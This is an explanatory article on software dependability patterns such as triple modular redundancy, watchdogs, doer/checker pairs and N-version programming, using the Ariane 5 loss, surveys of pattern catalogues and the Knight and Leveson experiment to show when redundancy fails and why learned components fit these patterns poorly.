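# Software dependability patterns: redundancy, monitoring and safe states, and their use in AI systems

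## What is a dependability pattern, and what does it protect against?

A dependability pattern is a documented, reusable design that keeps a system trustworthy when part of it fails. For example, three computers may calculate the same output and vote on it, so that two working computers outvote a faulty one. A timer may restart a controller that has stopped responding. Engineers use these patterns on the assumption that faults such as bugs and worn-out parts will occur. The patterns are meant to keep a fault from causing harm or a loss of service, not to prevent the fault itself. Engineers had used most of these designs for years before anyone documented them as patterns.

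Most of the field's vocabulary goes back to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". The paper also gives a second definition that is easier to check, the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This definition allows for the fact that every real system fails sometimes.

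Dependability covers several attributes. Reliability is continuity of correct service, and availability is readiness for it. A system can be highly available but unreliable. For example, a server that drops out for one second every hour is available 99.97% of the time but fails 24 times a day. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications. Avižienis and colleagues also list integrity, the absence of improper alterations, which is an attribute of computer security as well.

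### From fault to failure

Engineers use "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near synonyms in ordinary speech, for successive steps in how a system goes wrong. A fault is a cause, such as a mistake in a program. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure is the wrong service that users see. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and many errors never reach the user, for instance because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it.

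The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996 shows the whole sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the findings of the board that investigated it. The rocket tracked its attitude and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The unit's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, although on Ariane 5 it served no purpose after lift-off.

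The fault was in that routine. According to *Fel som leder till fel* (Nadjm-Tehrani, 2006), a Swedish course page that reprints the board's chain of events, an instruction converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The developers had found seven variables at risk of overflowing in this way but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80% and partly because they reasoned that the other three could not grow too large.

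The reasoning for one of the three, a value related to horizontal velocity, held only on Ariane 4's trajectory. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, the value overflowed and the conversion raised an exception, which was the error. The specification required the processor to shut down after any exception, so the unit failed.

When one component fails, its failure becomes a fault for the next component. The rocket's main computer received diagnostic data from the failed unit and treated them as flight data. It calculated a deviation that had not occurred and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct it. The rocket broke up at 39 seconds.

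A pattern interrupts this sequence at some point. Avižienis and colleagues call this fault tolerance, and distinguish it from fault prevention (keeping mistakes out), fault removal (finding and fixing them) and fault forecasting (estimating how many remain). On Ariane 5, a plausibility check in the main computer might have rejected the diagnostic data, but no unit was still working, so the computer would have had no valid data for steering. The board preferred to interrupt the sequence earlier and said the units should have kept sending their best estimate of the attitude.

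### Why an identical spare did not help

Ariane 5 carried a spare inertial unit, which ran in parallel with the active one and had identical hardware and software. The main computer would switch to the spare if the active unit failed. The spare failed first, and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

The design would have worked against a different kind of fault. Gleirscher and Kugele's survey of safety patterns, *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), divides faults by origin. Random faults come from ageing, wear or radiation in physical parts. Systematic faults come from mistakes in specification, design or implementation, and every identical copy contains them. Suppose each unit has a one in a thousand chance of breaking during a flight because of a random fault. If two units break independently, the chance of losing both is one in a million. Suppose instead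 that one flight in a thousand produces an input that the software cannot handle. Both units receive that input and run the same software, so the chance of losing both is still one in a thousand.

Lions traces the mistake to a habit in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures". If those are the only failures considered, shutting down a processor after an exception is sensible, because the exception means a part has broken and a working spare can take over. In this case, the shutdown disabled two units that had no physical fault.

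The rule that copies help only against random faults has one exception. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, which engineers can reproduce at will, from elusive ones, which depend on rare combinations of timing, load and internal state. Most of the bugs left in large, mature programs are elusive. Returning to an earlier state and rerunning the same code often gets past such a bug, because the rare combination does not recur. Tolerating a solid fault requires a separately designed version of the function. Every redundant design relies on an assumption about which faults will occur, and it protects only as far as that assumption is true.

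### When reliability and safety pull apart

In *Dependability Patterns*, a survey of the published patterns, Buckley and Fernandez (2023) call reliability a prerequisite of safety. That is right for an aircraft in flight, which cannot safely stop, but it is much less clear for a machine that harms nobody while it stands still.

An industrial press can have a watchdog that cuts the power when the controller stops responding. *Design Patterns for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Armoush, 2010) calculates how this changes the probability of an unsafe failure. Let R be the probability that the controller gets through a given period without failing, W the probability that the watchdog works, and C its coverage, the share of controller failures it detects. Without a watchdog, Armoush counts every controller failure as unsafe, so the probability of an unsafe failure is 1 − R. With one, it falls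 to (1 − R)(1 − WC).

With R at 0.99, a near-perfect watchdog and 60% coverage, unsafe failures drop from ten in a thousand periods to four. The controller still fails in ten, so the press is safer but no more reliable. In practice it is probably slightly less reliable, because the formula leaves out false alarms, each of which stops a press that was working properly. Making the watchdog stricter increases safety but reduces production, and in the extreme case the press is perfectly safe because nobody can switch it on. Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that conflict and force a trade-off.

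Safety also differs from reliability in that a system can cause harm even when none of its components has failed. Gleirscher and Kugele give the example of a mobile robot that kills someone because its designers never gave it the ability to stop early for moving obstacles. They acknowledge that one could count the missing function as a systematic fault. Avižienis and colleagues would count it as one, since for them a system fails when it does not do what it is meant to do, whatever its written specification says. Spare parts and voting would not have prevented the death, however the missing function is classified.

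### What a pattern document contains

The idea of a pattern comes from the architecture of buildings and towns, where Christopher Alexander described a pattern as a relation between a context, a problem and a solution. Software engineers adopted the idea in the 1990s, and safety engineers followed. They have not settled on one template. Armoush compared five and found that they differed in their fields and sometimes in the names for them. He added fields for a design's effect on safety, reliability, cost, ease of modification and running time, which the older templates mostly left out.

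Buckley and Fernandez describe a fairly full version. Besides Alexander's three parts, it includes forces, the constraints that any solution must respect; consequences, both good and bad; and known uses, which distinguish a pattern from a proposal by listing real systems in which the design has already worked.

The watchdog is a convenient example because it is small. Pont and Ong (2002), in *Using watchdog timers to improve the reliability of TTCS embedded systems*, explain the name with a burglary. An accomplice keeps throwing meat to the guard dog, and the dog stays quiet while the meat keeps coming. When it stops, the dog barks. Their account and Armoush's, put together, fill the template like this:

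| Field | Entry for a watchdog |
|---|---|
| Context | A controller must finish its tasks on a fixed schedule, in a machine that has a safe state or some corrective action available. |
| Problem | The controller may hang or run late, and a program that has hung cannot raise its own alarm. |
| Forces | The check must be cheap and must not slow the controller. It must survive whatever stopped the controller. A short time limit causes false alarms, and a long one leaves the machine without control. |
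| Solution | A separate timer with its own clock counts down. The controller restarts the count at regular intervals. If the count runs out, the timer resets the controller or shuts the machine down. |
| Consequences | Cost is low, and so is coverage: the timer catches only faults that disturb timing or sequence. A controller stuck in a loop that still restarts the timer escapes it. Under a lasting fault, the system may reset itself again and again. |
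| Known uses | NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft. |

*Mars Rover Experience with Threads* describes a scheduling fault on Pathfinder. A low-priority task that gathered weather data occasionally held up the high-priority task that ran the data bus. If a long, medium-priority communications task started at that moment, it kept the weather task from finishing, and the bus task had to wait for both. The watchdog timer then ran out and reset the whole system. The reset cleared the error but did not remove the fault, so the same failure could happen again the next time the three tasks coincided.

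The patterns also depend heavily on the numbers a designer chooses. Pont and Ong calculate that a car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 15 metres before a watchdog with a half-second limit begins to switch to emergency braking. The same limit may be adequate for a heating system. Tröger's lecture slides, *Fault Tolerance Patterns* (2011), accordingly describe a pattern as a template rather than a finished solution.

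### Patterns, tactics and safety arguments

A pattern is more detailed than a tactic, which is a single design principle such as redundancy, monitoring or recovery. Gleirscher and Kugele describe a tactic as narrowing the designer's choices without settling them. Buckley and Fernandez similarly say that a tactic has no detailed realisation of its own and that patterns supply one. For example, "check that the program runs in the expected order and on time" is a tactic. The watchdog pattern implements it with a timer, a separate clock, a restart signal and a line that cuts the power. Larger patterns combine several tactics.

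A safety argument uses evidence to support a claim about a particular system in a particular setting. The claim might be that no controller hang can leave a given press moving for more than a fifth of a second, and the evidence might include timing measurements and tests in which engineers deliberately hang the controller. Writers on safety have also turned recurring arguments into patterns, which makes them easier to confuse with design patterns. But including a watchdog in a design does not establish the claim, because someone still has to show that the time limit is short enough, that the power line works and that the hangs that matter stop the restart signal. Gleirscher and Kugele found a lack of research on how patterns improve safety claims.

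### Why learned components fit badly

Dependability patterns were developed for components whose correct behaviour someone could write down. A learned component, such as an image classifier or a language model, gets its behaviour from training on data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training examples as the component's specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. For inputs between the examples, the component has to interpolate, and engineers can only hope that it does so safely. They cannot easily fill the gap with written rules either. For example, it is not clear how to state formally, in terms of pixels, that an image contains a car.

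A learned component can also be wrong while running normally. When a classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, no part has broken, no exception has occurred, and the answer arrives on time, so a watchdog has nothing to react to. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure without warning an unsignalled failure. Conventional software produces these too, but the National Academies consider significant error rates a persistent property of learned components, partly because sensors capture the world incompletely and partly because the components are statistical.

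A trained component's mistakes depend on the input and cluster in certain kinds of cases. Training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones, so a medical imaging system from a university hospital may do worse at a rural hospital with a different mix of patients. Sometimes the component learns the wrong cue. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, and a second copy of it would do the same. Because the mistakes depend on the input, the R in a formula like Armoush's is not a fixed property of the component but changes with where it is used.

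Ariane's software arguably had the same weakness, since it worked on one rocket's trajectory and not on another's. But its engineers were able to list the seven risky variables, and a check against the new trajectory would have exposed the one that mattered. Engineers have no such list for a large neural network, and formal verification does not scale to it, so they have to rely on testing. They can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but in practice they have to train and test it on unfamiliar inputs that somebody has already thought of. They must then assume that those inputs resemble the ones the system will receive, which, according to the National Academies, nobody can check before deployment.

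## Which patterns does the literature list, and how do surveys sort them?

Engineers have published dependability patterns since the 1990s, in conference papers, theses and textbooks on real-time programming. Buckley and Fernandez knew of no general survey of them when they wrote theirs in 2023. They consulted 142 papers and describe 65 patterns, most in a few sentences. They say they did not search systematically. Their list has no entry for the watchdog or for the doer/checker pair, in which a simple component can block a complex one, although other entries refer to both.

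### Groups, policies and quality codes

Four of the groups are general. Reliability patterns help a system keep working correctly, and fault-tolerance patterns are the subset that uses redundancy to hide errors. Availability patterns prevent or shorten interruptions of service. Safety patterns deal with hazards that could lead to catastrophe. The other groups are more specialised. Hybrid patterns combine dependability with another requirement, usually security, and auxiliary patterns, such as voters and acceptance tests, serve as parts of larger patterns. Another group covers web services and clouds, and another covers recovery and auditing.

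Buckley and Fernandez acknowledge that the groups overlap, and they mention the doer/checker pair among both the reliability patterns and the safety patterns. Elsewhere they object that several papers use the word "safety" for designs that only improve reliability. The distinction is hard to make because the same redundant pair may improve only reliability in an industrial press but also safety in an aircraft.

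They also list policies, which describe what a pattern does about an error. A pattern can detect the error, mask it so that no failure follows, contain it within one part of the system, locate its source, or repair the faulty part by replacing or bypassing it. It can also let the system degrade gracefully, so quality drops in proportion to the severity of the failure. The policies are probably more useful to a designer than the groups. Two processors running the same calculation detect an error when their outputs differ, but this does not show which is wrong. Adding a third allows a majority vote, which masks the error. A heartbeat, a regular message by which a component shows that it is still running, only detects errors, so another pattern has to respond when the messages stop.

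Buckley and Fernandez then rate 23 patterns for the quality of their descriptions. The letter U marks an incomplete description, O an overloaded one, P a lack of precision, G a solution too narrow to reuse, N an unusual notation and M a misleading name. Seventeen patterns received a P, and most of those also received a U. They rated six as complete, and Buckley, Fernandez or both had co-written a description of each.

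The basis for comparison partly explains the ratings. They compared each pattern with a template that Fernandez had found convenient for security patterns, taken from a 1996 book on software architecture. They also expected precise diagrams, preferably in UML, a standard notation for software designs. Observer, Mediator and Strategy got poor ratings, although they come from *Design Patterns* (1994), which predates UML and is probably the best-known pattern book in software. The ratings measure how much rewriting a description needs before it can go into a uniform catalogue, not whether the design works.

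### Did the field stop in 2019?

Buckley and Fernandez found no papers on dependability patterns from after 2019, and they suggest that the common problems already had patterns by then. They also name machine learning as an area that had no patterns.

The first claim is too strong. *Combined Automotive Safety and Security Pattern Engineering Approach* appeared in 2020 in *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*, a journal that Buckley and Fernandez themselves name as a sign of how active dependability research is. *A Toolchain for Synthesizing and Validating Safety Architectures* followed in April 2023. Both papers cite *Building a safety architecture pattern system*, a 2013 catalogue by Preschern, Kajtazovic and Kreiner. Such work seems to combine existing patterns or automate the choice between them, so the weaker claim that few new general-purpose patterns appeared after 2019 may well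 hold.

The claim about machine learning was more accurate but out of date. In *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* (2019), Alex Serban argued that learned components needed new or adapted architecture patterns, which suggests that few existed. But by September 2022, Lu, Zhu and colleagues had released the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, which includes redundant components and the use of several models for one decision. The survey appeared more than a year later and does not mention the catalogue.

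### One design with several names, and one name for several designs

Buckley and Fernandez also found that authors keep rediscovering patterns and renaming them. In their own list, the arrangement in which one unit works while another stands ready to take over appears as Active–Passive Replication, Process Pairs, Failover Cluster, Load Balancer Hot Standby and Heterogeneous Redundancy. Each entry has a note that it is the same pattern or a variant of it.

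Using one name for two designs is more dangerous. Buckley and Fernandez treat Homogeneous Redundancy as another name for Active Replication, in which all the copies process the same input and the system compares their outputs. *Security Analysis of Safety Patterns* (Preschern, Kajtazovic and Kreiner, 2013) uses the same name for a working channel and a backup, with a fault detector that watches both and a switch between them. The first design detects faults when the outputs disagree, while the second detects only the faults that its detector recognises. A designer who confuses the two may leave the detector out of the safety analysis.

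Like names, numeric labels for the same pattern vary between sources. In *SafeDSE*, Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki (2026) follow the safety engineer Philip Koopman in using "2-of-2" for a pair of channels that runs only while both agree. In IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, the same pair is "1oo2", one out of two, because either channel alone can trigger the shutdown.

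### Sorting by place, by tactic and by artefact

The early collections reflect the systems their authors worked on. According to Buckley and Fernandez, Titos Saridakis began in 2002 with 13 patterns, including several for detecting that a processor has failed. He later wrote separate collections on containing faults, returning to a saved state and degrading gracefully, so together his collections roughly follow the course of an error. Many designs in later safety catalogues, including the sanity check and the safety executive, come from Bruce Powel Douglass's textbooks on real-time systems.

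Robert Hanmer came from telecommunications, where equipment has to run for years. One pattern from that field is the leaky bucket counter. Each fault in a unit lowers the counter and time raises it again, so an occasional fault has no effect but a burst takes the unit out of service. Hanmer's 2007 book, *Patterns for Fault Tolerant Software*, contains both Minimize Human Intervention, which keeps operators from making things worse by acting on impulse, and Maximize Human Participation, which lets knowledgeable people guide the handling of errors. A system can follow both if someone decides which people should guide the handling of which errors.

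Armoush sorts 15 patterns by technology: eight for hardware, five for software and two that combine them. This grouping shows where the extra parts go but not which faults they handle. For example, the hardware chapter includes the heterogeneous duplex, a pair of channels designed differently to survive design mistakes, and the watchdog, which often reacts to a program that has hung. Armoush adds decision trees for choosing a pattern that start from the problem, such as random hardware faults, software faults or the monitoring of a program's sequence. Each entry also contains recommendations for the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, which run from 1 to 4 as the demands on a safety function increase.

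*Building a safety architecture pattern system* revises published patterns and connects them through safety arguments. Each pattern has a diagram that breaks the claim "the system maintains its safety functionality" into smaller claims and names the tactics that support them. The paper uses these diagrams to work out which patterns refine or resemble one another. A designer can also start from a tactic, such as comparison or diverse redundancy, and find the patterns that use it.

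*Security Analysis of Safety Patterns*, a later paper by the same three authors, examines what an attacker could do to each design. It sorts threats by whether the attack corrupts the output, forces the system into a safe state or leaves it fully functional. An attacker who has broken into one of several identical channels can probably break into the others with little extra effort, so identical copies help as little against attacks as they do against a shared software fault. Voters and switches need particular protection because each is a single point of failure. Blocking the input only stops the service if the system can safely switch off, but it threatens safety if the system has to keep running.

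Gleirscher and Kugele sort patterns by the kind of engineering artefact being reused: specifications, behaviours, decompositions into components, transformations of one design into another, arguments and procedures. They place Armoush's thesis under decomposition alone. The other categories can include material that most catalogues leave out, such as a rule for rewriting an architecture into a safer one, or a standard argument that engineers have dealt with a particular risk.

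For each decomposition, they also record how the system behaves after a fault. Duplex, voting and multi-version designs keep the function going, while watchdogs, sanity checks and doer/checker pairs bring the system to a safe state. They found that many studies lack a model of how a design affects the whole system. Someone who adds a pattern may claim that it makes a component more reliable, the system more reliable or the system safer, but evidence for one claim does not establish the others.

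### The main patterns side by side

The table combines these catalogues. Most entries for duplex, voting and multi-version patterns follow Preschern and colleagues, and many of the others follow Buckley and Fernandez.

| Pattern | Other names | Faults covered | Reaction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous duplex | Standby spare, dynamic redundancy | Random | Switches to an identical backup | Double hardware |
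| Heterogeneous duplex | Diverse redundancy | Random and systematic | Switches to a differently designed backup | Double hardware and development; every change made twice |
| Triple modular redundancy | 2oo3, homogeneous triplex | Random | Outvotes the faulty channel | Triple hardware; a very reliable voter |
| M-out-of-N | MooN, M/N parallel redundancy | Random; systematic too if the channels differ | Accepts a result that at least M channels give | N sets of hardware; extra development if the channels differ |
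| 2-of-2 pair | 1oo2 in IEC 61508 | Random; systematic too if the channels differ | Goes silent when the channels disagree | A full second channel |
| N-version programming | – | Systematic, except mistakes in the shared specification | Votes among separately written versions | N developments; every change made N times |
| Acceptance voting | – | Systematic, except mistakes in the shared specification | Tests each output and votes among those that pass | N developments and a test |
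| Recovery block | – | Systematic, if the test notices the error | Restores the earlier state and runs another version | Several developments and a test; extra time after a failed test |
| Doer/checker pair | Monitor-actuator, actuation monitor | Systematic; random too if the checker has its own hardware | Blocks the doer; needs a safe state | A checker, usually much smaller than the doer |
| Sanity check | – | Any that produce a clearly unreasonable output | Stops the action; needs a safe state | A rough check |
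| Watchdog | – | Those that disturb timing or sequence | Resets or shuts down | A timer |
| Safety executive | – | Those that its watchdog notices | Manages the shutdown | An extra component |
| Heartbeat | Are You Alive | Those that silence a component | None of its own; it only detects | Regular messages |
| Checkpoint-rollback | Checkpoint-based recovery | Those that do not recur on a second run | Returns to the last saved state | Saved states; repeated work |
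| Circuit breaker | – | Slow or failing remote services | Stops calling the service for a while | A wrapper around each call |

Some of the source entries are internally inconsistent. In the entry for the homogeneous duplex, Preschern and colleagues state that the pattern masks systematic as well as random faults. Two identical modules cannot mask a systematic fault that both contain, as the failure of the inertial units on Ariane 5 showed. In the same entry, they recommend the pattern only where systematic errors are rare, and they mention only random errors in the summary of benefits. The table follows that summary.

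### Coverage depends on placement

In the doer/checker row, the faults covered depend on where the checker runs. Most catalogues don't specify this because they describe patterns independently of any particular computer. A checker on the doer's own processor core can still detect a mistake in the doer's program, because it uses a different algorithm. It does not cover random hardware faults in that core, since one fault could disable both the doer and the checker.

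*SafeDSE*, a design tool published in October 2026, makes the placement of components on hardware part of the pattern. Its catalogue links each pattern to the fault classes it covers, and usually gives a placement rule for each class. A rule may require two components to share a core, or to run on different cores, different types of core, or different circuit cards (which do not share a power supply or clock). Two of the doer/checker entries have the same structure but different placement rules. One requires the doer and checker to run on separate cores and covers random hardware faults, while the other requires them to share a core and covers systematic faults.

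Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki use "systematic" more narrowly than most of the literature, to mean faults that differ between types of core and their compilers, or between algorithms. Their model doesn't cover a design mistake repeated in every implementation, so running two copies on different types of core doesn't show that the copies were designed independently.

The tool works on streaming programs, which process a continuous flow of sound, images or sensor data. An engineer supplies the program, the SIL each function needs, the faults to cover and, if necessary, a limit on the time per processing cycle. The tool then runs a single search to choose the patterns, cores, execution order and hardware to buy, and tries to prove that no cheaper design exists within its model. In one test, the cheapest design needed three cores to cover random hardware faults but only two to cover systematic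 faults, because in the second case checkers could share a core with their doers.

Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki tested the single search against simple rules that choose the patterns first and place them afterwards. They used nine benchmark instances, eight of them variants of the same speech-processing program and the ninth an image filter. With no limit on cycle time, the rule "take the pattern with the fewest components" matched the single search on all nine. When they limited the cycle to 1.25 times the shortest achievable one, the rule produced no workable design for six of the nine.

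The reason is a loop in the 2-of-2 pair, which that rule selects for functions at SIL 3. A function passes its data to a full copy and cannot start its next run until the copy has returned a verdict. If the function takes time *T* and the copy takes *T′*, a cycle cannot be shorter than *T* + *T′*. In the speech program this is 170 + 170 = 340 time units, while the shortest achievable cycle is 235. The experiments assume that a checker takes 30% as long as the function it checks, so the loop with a checker takes 170 + 51 = 221 units, which fits within 235.

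This advantage depends on the assumptions. When Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki allowed two cycles for a verdict to return, every rule found a workable design on every instance, although some of the designs cost up to 30% more than the best one. When they used a cost model in which the doer may have a lower SIL and diverse development has a price, a rule that took the cheapest pattern matched the single search everywhere. The prices and running times are illustrative, and on randomly generated programs the tool reliably proved that its result was the cheapest only up to 16 functions. The experiments are good evidence that patterns and placement affect each other, but weak evidence of how much a real project would save.

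*SafeDSE* also generates a safety argument for the chosen design. The argument branches from a main claim down to leaves, each of which either cites a check or marks a claim that still needs support. A separate program performs the checks, which cover placement, SILs, the separation of functions and timing. In the three arguments that Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki analysed, checks supported 16 of 31 leaves, 19 of 39 and 33 of 53, or between 49 and 62%. These percentages measure how much of the argument follows from the layout, not how safe the design is. An engineer still has to show that a checker would recognise a wrong output, that the redundant parts have no other common cause of failure and that the system reaches its safe state in time.

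Even the checked part was unreliable at first. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki corrupted correct designs in 421 ways, each breaking one requirement. The first version of the checking program accepted 230 of the corrupted designs, and the generator produced a safety argument for every one of those. The current version rejects all 421. Another early error came from a gap in the catalogue. One design protected a function with three separately written versions, a pattern missing from the catalogue then in use. The generator produced a well-formed argument that left out the three versions and justified the function "by development process alone". The tool now does not generate an argument if a pattern in the design is missing from the catalogue.

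## When do extra copies or versions make a system more reliable?

Extra copies make a system more reliable if they rarely fail together and the system can pick out a correct output when they disagree. Triple modular redundancy, N-version programming and the related patterns differ mainly in how they pick that output. None of them can keep the copies from failing together, and for software, making such failures rare has turned out to be harder than picking a correct output.

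### Three copies and a vote

Triple modular redundancy runs three identical channels in parallel, and a voter passes on the output that at least two of them agree on. The system continues without a pause when one channel deviates, but the voter does not diagnose or repair that channel. For numerical outputs, the designer also has to define what counts as agreement. Armoush suggests treating two outputs as equal when they differ by less than a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is too small, healthy channels appear to disagree, and if it is too large, the voter accepts slightly wrong values.

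Let R be the probability that a channel works, and suppose that channels fail independently. All three work with probability R³. Exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R), because any one of the three may be the one that fails. The system works in both cases, so its reliability is

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

If each channel fails with probability 0.01, the system fails with probability of about 0.0003, which makes failure 34 times less likely than with a single channel.

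Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables all three at once. The common cause has a 0.001 probability of bringing the system down. The remaining failures, at 0.009 per channel, add about 0.0002, for a total of about 0.0012. The improvement shrinks from 34-fold to eightfold, and adding a fourth and fifth channel could not bring the probability of system failure below 0.001.

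Voting can also make a system less reliable. The gain over a single channel is 3R² − 2R³ − R = R(1 − R)(2R − 1), which is negative when R is below 0.5. At R = 0.4, for example, the voted system works only 35% of the time, because two wrong channels are more common than two right ones. This can matter even when the channels are reliable overall, because a program that is right on almost every input may still be wrong more than half the time on a few kinds of input.

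Every output passes through the voter, so the voter is a single point of failure, and the system's reliability is the voter's reliability multiplied by that of the rest. If the voter and each of the three channels have a reliability of 0.99, the system's reliability is 0.9897, slightly lower than that of one channel without a voter. Armoush recommends either a very simple voter or three separate ones. A sensor that all three channels share is also a single point of failure.

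Identical copies share every solid fault, but they can still help against elusive faults, which depend on rare internal states, if the copies do not run in exact step. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, whose systems ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. These systems tolerated 82% of software failures because the two machines were rarely in the same state.

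### Choosing between separately written versions

In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification. The premise, as Torres-Pomales (2000) puts it in *Software Fault Tolerance*, is that "software built differently should fail differently". The versions usually run on separate computers, and a voter waits for the slowest version to finish, then takes the majority output.

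When two of three versions fail, the number of possible outputs affects whether the voter can detect the failure. If the versions calculate a number, the two that failed will probably produce different wrong numbers, so the voter finds no majority and can send the system to a safe state. If the output is yes or no, the two failed versions necessarily agree and outvote the correct one.

Some systems use only two versions and fall back on something safer when the two disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold for long enough, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and a disagreement turned the signals red.

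A recovery block runs one version at a time. It first saves a checkpoint, which records the input and the state of the system. The primary version then runs, and an acceptance test checks whether the result is reasonable. If the result passes, the system uses it. Otherwise it returns to the checkpoint, runs the next version and tests that result too. If every version fails, the block reports an overall failure. Usually only the primary runs, so the pattern needs no extra computers, but in the worst case all N versions run and the calculation takes N times as long.

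The quality of the acceptance test limits how reliable a recovery block can be. Suppose each version fails with probability 0.01, versions fail independently, and the test catches 90% of wrong results and never rejects a right one. With two versions, Armoush's formula gives a failure probability of 0.00109. Nearly all of that probability comes from wrong results that pass the test. A third version would lower the figure only to 0.00101, because it never runs after a wrong result has passed.

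In acceptance voting, all versions run in parallel, each output goes through an acceptance test, and the voter considers only the outputs that pass. If none passes, the system reports a failure. If one passes, the voter forwards it. If two pass and agree, the voter forwards their output; if they disagree, the system either follows a preset order of preference or raises an exception. If three or more pass, the voter takes a vote. The test can remove two wrong outputs that would have outvoted a right one, but it can also reject the right outputs by mistake, so that the voter forwards a wrong one.

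In N-self-checking programming, each component checks itself, either with an acceptance test or by comparing the outputs of two versions. With comparison, four versions run as two pairs. If the versions in one pair disagree, the system discards that pair's output and uses the other's. This design tolerates the failure of any one version, but the comparison cannot detect an error when both versions in a pair give the same wrong answer.

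Armoush's reliability formulas for all these software patterns assume that versions fail independently.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They suspected it was false because people working alone on a hard problem still tend to make the same mistakes, for example with boundary cases.

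Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote 18, all in Pascal and from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each student also received a function for comparing decimal numbers, because in an earlier experiment tiny rounding differences had made correct programs appear to disagree. Before the main test, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random cases, to avoid removing the same faults from all of them.

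The 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same input if the programs failed independently. Their figures imply about 126 such inputs in the million, but they counted 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

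This count treated programs as failing together if they failed on the same run, even if their wrong answers differed. Each run produced 241 results, and a program failed if any of them was wrong, although only the launch decision was a true output. A voter that compared only the launch decisions would probably have failed less often than the count suggests.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' mathematics, not to the specification. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the program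 by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others.

However, programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more failed on the same input only eight times.

The experiment covered a single problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for other programs. They wrote in 1986 that calculations based on independence may overstate reliability, but that the result did not mean N-version programming never works. When supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, Knight and Leveson said in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that it tested one hypothesis, the statistical independence of failures. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus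 (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and again found far more coincident failures than chance would produce.

### Why separate teams are not enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), published a year before the full report of the experiment, showed how programs can fail together even if their programmers share nothing but the task. The model assumes that some inputs are harder than others. An input's difficulty, θ, is the proportion of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it.

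If two teams work independently, both of their programs fail on a given input with probability θ². To get the probability for a random input, one averages θ² over all inputs, which gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability of joint failure if the programs failed independently. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Inputs to any realistic task vary in difficulty, so the programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams writing them are kept strictly apart.

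Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has only five possible inputs. The last two columns show how much each input adds to the probability that one program fails and to the probability that two programs fail together.

| Input | How often it occurs | Difficulty θ | One program fails | Both programs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.00010 | 0.00001 |
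| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.00240 | 0.00144 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.00221 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be 0.0058², or about 0.00003. The actual probability is 110 times higher. If the first program has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, and the second program is likely to fail on those too. In this example, the second program fails in 64% of the cases where the first does.

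A second program still helps in a protection system where either channel can order a shutdown, because such a system fails only if both channels do. Majority voting, however, would make the system in the table slightly less reliable if the failed programs agree on the wrong output. At least two of three programs would fail on 0.63% of inputs, compared with 0.58% for a single program. The threshold of 0.5 applies to each input separately, and most programs fail on inputs 3 and 4, so on those inputs a majority is more likely to be wrong than a single program is.

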